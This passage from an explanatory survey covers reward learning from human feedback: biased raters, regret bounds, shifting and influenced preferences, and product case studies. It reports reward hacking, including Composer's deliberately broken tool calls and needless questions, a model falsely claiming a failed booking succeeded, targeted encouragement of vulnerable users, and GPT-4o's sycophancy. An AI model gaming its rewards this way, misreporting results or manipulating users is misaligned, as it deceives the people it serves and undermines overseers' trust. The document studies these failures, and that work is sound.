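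This calculation works only if the learner has information showing that the evaluator missed the first vulnerability. Otherwise, it has two equivalent blocks with ratings of 1 and −4, and a least-squares fit would average the ratings and put the cost at 2.5.

### A human who errs in particular contexts

Random mistakes slow learning but don't change which reply the system learns to prefer. If users accidentally pick the worse reply in 20% of comparisons, the better reply still wins most of them. Errors concentrated on particular subjects can be much more harmful.

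Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studied feedback that is biased in a fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. The learner has to distinguish two possible worlds that differ only in which action is better in those contexts. In the proofs, comparisons in the affected contexts favour one action with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Comparisons elsewhere are coin tosses. If choosing the wrong world's policy loses $\gamma$, then after $n$ comparisons the worst-case expected loss is at least

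$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

To reduce the loss to $\eta$, the learner therefore needs at least on the order of $\log(\gamma/\eta)/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. If 5% of contexts are affected, reducing the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes at least about 800 comparisons when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at least 80,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

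If something flags the affected contexts, the learner can ask for comparisons only there, and about 230 are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It must still wait for about 4,600 contexts, because only one in twenty is affected. Without flags, a learner that counted all the answers together would have to detect a preference of half a percentage point, which would take about 92,000 comparisons. Compared with that learner, flags reduce the number of comparisons about 400-fold and the wait about twentyfold.

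Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a flag, such as training two preference models on different data and flagging the contexts where they disagree. If the flag catches only half of the affected contexts, the wait doubles.

However, the paper's description of the feedback doesn't match its proofs. According to the description, comparisons favour the truly better action with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\frac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Suppose long answers are better in the first world and brief ones in the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, long answers win 60% of comparisons in both worlds, so no amount of data can tell the two worlds apart. The proofs instead assume that the learner knows how comparisons relate to the truth in each world, so it only has to detect a weak signal. If people tend to favour the worse action, a flag helps only if the learner also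 knows the direction of the error or can ask someone who judges those contexts correctly.

Deliberate corruption has a similar effect. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) shows that if an adversary corrupts $C$ comparisons in a problem with $d$ features, regret can be at least of order $dC$. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of all comparisons, regret can therefore grow linearly with the number of comparisons.

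Experiments suggest that raters are often inconsistent and may not notice errors in their own data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of that variation may be justified, since the prompts were not identical. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and people did not notice 91% of the swaps.

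Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal, but results on the standard accuracy test hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, using the reward model to pick the best of several replies was no better than picking at random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising.

### What a regret bound on ratings guarantees

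A learner can have low regret in all these examples, because a regret bound covers only the signal the learner receives. Suppose that in the CUDA example the penalty for a hidden failure is 105 instead of 6, and the user assigns only a 4% probability to one. Hiding errors then has an apparent value of 3.9, compared with 3.5 for normal logging, but its true value is −46.5. A learner that always hides errors has zero regret on the user's ratings, yet does worse than normal logging by 50 per job. If we raise the penalty further and lower the user's suspicion to match, we can make the true loss as large as we like while the apparent values barely change.

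To say anything about true reward, the bound needs an assumption that connects the two. For example, suppose each action's apparent value is within $e$ of its true value. Then a regret of $R$ on the ratings means a true regret of at most

$$R + 2eT,$$

because the learner may overrate the action it takes by $e$ and underrate the best one by $e$. With $e = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 200, and better exploration can't reduce it.

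A learner can find the best action as long as the ratings rank it first, even if the values themselves are wrong. For example, a user who halves every rating still leads the learner to the right choice.

### Can a better model of the human restore the link?

A better model of the human can prevent some of these failures, but not all of them. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user in four versions of their software-installation examples. Standard training never found the best policy. A learner with a correct model of the user's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to determine the reward, and the learner still hid errors. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

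The model of the user doesn't have to be perfect. If the feedback determines the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The harder problem is getting the model, because a person's behaviour may not reveal it.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who misperceives rewards. Suppose two actions succeed 70% and 40% of the time, but the user misses half of all successes. This user behaves exactly like an attentive user whose actions succeed 35% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish the two users, however long they watch. The mistake doesn't change which action is best, but the observer can't tell how good either action is.

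Confirmation bias can affect the choice itself. Biechy and colleagues modelled a user who ignores more failures the more confident they are in an action. With positive probability, this user stays with a worse action forever. An observer can detect the bias by making the user's chosen action fail many times in a row, because only an unbiased user will give up on it. But the test means deliberately giving people bad results, and it can't detect the user who overlooks half of all successes, because it includes no successes to overlook.

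Another option is to use a model flexible enough to include the truth. Lang and Forré proved that a learner can infer the right values using a model that can represent everything the true model can, provided that the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the larger model. A more flexible model is more likely to include the truth but can also leave more ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not yet tested this.

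*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) introduced a setting in which the learner sees a person's reaction, such as a facial expression, but never the reward behind it. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) explains that earlier work assumed the reaction depends only on the reward. This assumption fails when people express the same satisfaction differently, so the paper lets reactions vary with the context. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to multi-step tasks, and its method recovered the true rewards accurately in experiments. All these methods still need some assumption about how reactions relate to rewards.

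Designers can also give less weight to feedback from situations where people tend to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this discards good judgements along with bad ones, since some people avoid the bias even in those situations.

Showing people more of what happened requires less guesswork about their beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators rarely have time to check everything an agent did. Checking a random sample may be enough. Suppose inspectors check a random share $q$ of the CUDA jobs and reveal any hidden failure, while the user's beliefs about the other jobs stay the same. If training averages the ratings, the apparent value of hiding errors falls from 4.5 to $4.5 - 1.5q$. In the original example, inspectors would have to check more than two thirds of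 the jobs before normal logging looked better. When a hidden failure carries a penalty of 105 and the user suspects one only 4% of the time, checking 1% of jobs is enough, because each revealed failure lowers the average so much. This works only if the inspectors can recognise hidden failures.

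## What if people change, or the agent changes them?

Even someone who sees everything an assistant does and judges it accurately may want something different next month, which the basic model assumes won't happen. Tastes can change independently of the assistant, as when a beginner becomes an expert and starts to prefer brief answers, or they can change because of the assistant's replies. A learner can adapt to outside change with some added regret, but when the learner causes the change, low regret may no longer mean that it is doing well.

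### When people change on their own

If tastes change, there may be no single policy that is good throughout. Theorists therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy in each round. The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on the amount of change. One measure of change is $S$, the number of stretches without any change. Another is $V$, which takes the largest change in any action's expected reward from each round to the next and adds these up.

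Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ without contexts, and gave one that nearly achieves it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*, achieved dynamic regret of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{KST},\; (KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}$$

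with contexts, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the policy class. In their version, $V$ also counts changes in the mix of contexts. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions give:

| How tastes change | S | V | √(KST) | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two approval rates, 0.7 and 0.4, swap four times | 5 | 1.2 | 316 | 621 |
| They swap every 100 rounds | 100 | 29.7 | 1,414 | 1,811 |
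| One rate drifts by 0.0001 every round | 10,000 | 1 | More than 10,000 | 585 |

Without any change, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 141. Counting changes works better for a few sudden ones, and adding up their sizes works better for slow drift.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains the two-thirds power by dividing the horizon into stretches of $\tau$ rounds. The best action can change at the start of each stretch, and its advantage over the others is $\sqrt{K/\tau}$, the hardest gap for a problem of that length. The learner therefore loses about $\sqrt{K\tau}$ per stretch. With $V = 1$, the 10,000 rounds divide into 17 stretches of about 585 rounds, each with a gap of 0.058 and a loss of about 34.

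The average loss per round is of order $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, so it never shrinks to zero if tastes keep changing at a steady rate. Halving it would require tastes to change eight times more slowly.

A learner in a changing world has to discard old data. Suppose long answers have an approval rate of 0.7 over 5,000 advice requests, then drop to 0.2, while brief answers stay at 0.4. A learner that averages all its past rewards needs another 7,500 long answers before its estimate for them falls below 0.4. One that averages only the latest 500 rewards needs about 300 long answers, but its estimate is about three times as noisy as an average over 5,000. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between "remembering" and "forgetting".

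The learner also has to keep checking actions it has stopped using. If brief answers improve while the assistant gives only long ones, its data won't show the improvement. In the stationary problem, Lai and Robbins's formula allowed only about 24 more brief answers between the 10,000th and the millionth advice request, far too few to notice a change promptly. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that these checks are still needed when rewards are less noisy. They are also needed when the learner will settle for an action that is good enough. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies regret that counts only shortfalls below a satisfactory level. In a stationary problem where some action meets that level, this regret can stay below a fixed limit forever, but in general a single change makes it grow like $\log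 T$.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know $S$ or $V$ in advance. It regularly compares each policy's estimated regret on recent data with the estimate from older data, and restarts if they differ too much. To collect data for these tests, it sometimes returns to one of its earlier, more exploratory ways of choosing actions. These "replay phases" have random lengths because smaller changes take longer to detect. Some changes don't matter because they leave the best action the same. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2023) cites later algorithms for bandits without contexts whose regret depends only on severe changes in the best action.

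People can also report a change themselves. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. In October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words, though it combines these instructions with other signals. Trattner argues that a request to drop a topic should hold for a stated period, whatever the person clicks on in the meantime.

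### When the learner causes the change

Suppose a news feed can show a sensational or a plain headline, and sensational ones make readers trust the feed less in the next round. The chance of a click depends on both the current headline and the previous one:

| Previous headline | Sensational now | Plain now |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A sensational headline gets 0.1 more clicks per round than a plain one, whatever headline came before it. A learner that tries the two styles in random order will measure an average of 0.6 for sensational headlines and 0.5 for plain ones, and will settle on sensational headlines. It then gets about 4,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds, but would have gotten 7,000 by always showing plain headlines.

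The learner's ordinary regret is nevertheless zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why. Write $r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$ for a reward that can depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret against the best fixed action is

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\right].$$

It changes one action at a time and keeps the history that the learner produced. In that history readers already distrust the feed, so a plain headline would have earned only 0.3. Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which compares whole courses of action:

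$$\max_a \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\ldots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t).$$

By this measure the sensational feed has a regret of about 3,000. A feed that always shows plain headlines has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 1,000, because a sensational headline would have gained 0.1 in any single round. The two measures rank the feeds in opposite orders. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, which it doesn't in this example.

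No algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than $T$. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take any action that the learner chooses in the first round with positive probability $p$. If the learner chooses that action, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. Always taking any other action would earn 1 per round, so the learner's policy regret is about $pT$. With two actions, one of them has a $p$ of at least a half, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its rewards. The "Heaven or Hell" problem has the same difficulty.

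The situation is better if people forget. Suppose rewards depend only on the current action and the previous $m$. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau > m$, and treat the block's average reward as a single observation. If a bandit algorithm has ordinary regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the block version has policy regret of at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

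For an algorithm with square-root regret, the best block length is about $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds, each block lasts about 22 rounds. In the news example, a block of plain headlines that follows a sensational block averages 0.68 clicks per round, and a sensational block that follows a plain one averages 0.42, so the learner's data now correctly favor plain headlines. But if trust took months to recover, each block would have to last months too.

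### Is a myopic learner safer?

The block method makes a learner take account of its effect on people, which can also be a reason for concern. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed them to him. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns 100 in total over three rounds. Contextual bandit algorithms are normally myopic, meaning that they maximise only the current round's reward. A myopic learner would count only the −100 and not show Bob the theories. Since the reward for changing people usually comes later, some researchers argue that myopic learners are safer.

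The headlines show one weakness of this argument. The myopic feed isn't rewarded for making readers distrustful, but optimizing for clicks has that side effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon can reveal such harms, and that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Myopia also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single reply.

Another weakness is that a learner designed to be myopic may not behave that way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender, for example, can change what its users like or drive some of them away. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. The danger is that a recommender could raise its accuracy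 by making users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a myopic agent should always defect, although it would get more reward in the long run by cooperating. The researchers count cooperation as a failure because an agent that gives up reward now to improve its future situation might also improve it by changing its users.

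Simple learners trained only on immediate reward almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer training loop, called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on immediate reward. One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after their earlier actions have taken effect. A learner that has been cooperating starts the last round before a replacement in a better position, so it tends to score higher and be copied.

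One learner failed even without an outer loop. It used Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, which here amounts to the epsilon-greedy method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time. Because it tends to repeat its last action, much of its data comes from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection. This happened only under starting conditions the researchers chose to favour cooperation, but it shows that ignoring future rewards in the training objective isn't always enough to prevent it.

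Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The user base also changed faster, and typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below. The researchers built the possibility of these shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice. The pattern also depended on the user base changing faster than individual interests.

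A company could create a similar outer loop without meaning to. It might train a recommender on immediate clicks but choose between versions by how many users are still active after three months. This would favour versions that change users in ways that keep them active.

The researchers' proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any investment in the future benefits another learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning runs ended with mostly cooperation. There were exceptions with small populations, such as ten learners with replacement after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on the shifts under population-based training. Without the outer loop, it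 mainly made learning harder, because the copies had become different and what worked for one user population no longer suited another.

### Predicting how a system will change people

Designers can also try to measure a system's influence and penalise it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. They use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They evaluate the recommended items by users' preferences at that point in the simulation, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. An item that users would like only after the recommender has changed their preferences scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

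The following results come from simulated users, and the totals include rounding. "Long-horizon" means the recommender was trained with reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
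| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both reference points.

In those tests the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users changed. When they trained the recommenders on a learned model of users instead, the penalised version still did far better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a designer relying on it would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated the harm. The simulation also gave the recommender a clear opportunity to manipulate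 users, and real preferences may depend on much more than the content people see.

### Which changes are unwelcome?

A penalty for every departure from someone's initial preferences would also penalise a good teacher. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a piano student who hates the first lesson and loves playing ever after. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore argues that the mathematics alone may not determine whether an influence is acceptable. The authors compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Five of these are:

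| Whose judgement counts? | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had before the influence |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop in a better way |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold | May permit only doing nothing |

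For example, a therapy chatbot that follows a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Sticking to initial preferences doesn't even stop an agent from influencing people. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there.

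The last objective in the table allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. This avoids choosing between the person's earlier and later selves, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people help each other without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

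### Evidence from feeds and assistants

Experiments on real users show that recommendations can have lasting effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. The researchers found no effect on party identification or hostility between parties.

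Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A test that only switches the algorithm off would miss this effect because it starts from a history the algorithm has already shaped. Ordinary regret misses the harm from sensational headlines for the same reason. However, people in the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so differences between the groups could explain part of the asymmetry.

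A lasting change in behaviour doesn't always mean that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that showed celebrity videos encouraging users to go to bed. But late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that users already liked celebrity content but the recommender had rarely shown it to them. The campaign forced the recommender to explore, and it then learned from users' responses, so in this interpretation the recommender changed more than the users did.

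Conversations with assistants can also change what people choose next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI system or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect held even for people who had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

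Part of this shift may be ordinary learning, since participants rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected. Finding a useful source of support isn't necessarily harmful. But *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) notes that the month-long study used routine conversations with no special emotional design, while companies have strong incentives to increase time spent and return visits.

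Reliance can also grow while people enjoy the relationship less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested AI systems adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking systems increased reliance by 8.6 percentage points, and their effects on attachment grew over the weeks even as the quality of the relationship declined. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey that followed 114 people for over a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. The survey had no control group, so it can't show whether using AI caused the change. A learner that counted return visits as reward would treat growing dependence as success, even if people enjoyed the visits less.

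## What has happened when products learned from user reactions?

Several companies have trained products directly on their users' reactions. The closest match to a contextual bandit is Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. The context is the code, the action is a suggestion or no suggestion, and the feedback is whether the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, as The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports. The editor became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

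### When should an editor make a suggestion?

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model should suggest nothing when it is unlikely to be right. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how to achieve this with three rewards: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

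$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any other threshold $\tau$, the rewards would be $1-\tau$ for an accepted suggestion and $-\tau$ for a rejected one. If there were no penalty for rejections, the model would always suggest something. If the reward were the acceptance rate itself, the model would do best by making only the few suggestions most likely to be accepted. The reward Cursor uses is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

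The model is not given $p$. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. If the model shows a certain suggestion with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q(p - 0.25)$, so raising $q$ increases the expected reward when $p$ is above 25% and decreases it when $p$ is below 25%. Acceptances raise $q$ and rejections lower it, in proportion to their rewards, so on average $q$ moves in the direction that increases the expected reward.

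This calculation needs reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor could have reweighted older data by propensities, but it chose to release new versions quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour cycle covered about 33 million on average.

The model gets no feedback when it shows nothing, so it can get stuck in the same way as a greedy learner. If its early suggestions in an unusual programming language were poor, it might stop making them and never get evidence that later versions would do better. Random choices prevent this only if the model still makes occasional suggestions.

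The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. On the same traffic, programmers would therefore accept about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$ times the old number) and reject far fewer.

A higher acceptance rate isn't always a clear gain. In live tests described in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a filter that hid unpromising completions raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that programmers wrote with completions.

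### Two loopholes in an agent's reward

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described similar training for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and what it does affects the user's next message. The bandit model therefore fits less well than it does for Tab. Cursor turned billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updated the model, checked it on standard tests and released it, all in about five hours. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, the trained model improved on all three reported measures:

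| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

In training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

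Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training, like a reward of 0. If an agent gets 100 tasks and succeeds on all 70 easy ones and 6 of the 30 hard ones, its average reward is 0.52. If it breaks its tool calls on every hard task, those examples are discarded and the average rises to 1, although it succeeds on six fewer tasks.

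This loophole broke the assumption that the learner sees the reward of every action it takes. The agent's own actions caused the missing rewards, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward also encouraged them when the request was clear. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

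In Tab, a reward of 0 for doing nothing is sensible because the programmer can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to change their code still needs the change, so a reward of 0 for asking a question ignored the delay.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, but argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted trick "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is convincing for tricks that annoy users or change a statistic that someone is watching, but much less so for tricks that users like.

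### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

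Besides the user ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable replies.

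An extra signal can have this effect even if the main one still works. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on ratings, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights the company used.

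OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training makes a model better at winning approval, its score on a test that measures approval will rise, whether or not its replies help users. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source.

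The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests and block future launches over behaviour problems even if A/B results were good.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The other rewards were for helpfulness and safety, with weights of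 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate in a live test |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. At that rate, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

But average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell for both trained versions. The replies became more "positive and bubbly". With too much optimisation, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell can attract one without improving the answer. The reward model for hearts also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

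Han and colleagues chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in the second week, and because predicted and actual heart rates had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the model. But this correlation shows only that the reward model could predict hearts, and people may return to a chatbot without benefiting from it. The researchers warn against using the heart score alone.

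### Learning to single out vulnerable users

Before either company reported these results, an experiment with simulated users had found more serious problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained language model and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one scenario, the model used a booking tool that returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy scenario, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

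The model learned this even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. It encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A contextual bandit learner has every reason to do the same. Suppose users approve of two kinds of reply at these rates:

| | Other users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reply | 80% | 30% |
| Encouraging reply | 10% | 90% |

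A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would get its highest average approval rate, 79%, by always giving the careful reply. Encouraging everyone would lower the rate to 11.6%. But if the model could use anything in the conversation to tell the groups apart, it would do best by encouraging only the vulnerable users, which would raise the average to 80.2%. In the experiment, the background information about vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the researchers removed these explicit hints.

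Overall averages barely reveal such a policy. In the example, approval changes by only 1.2 percentage points, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

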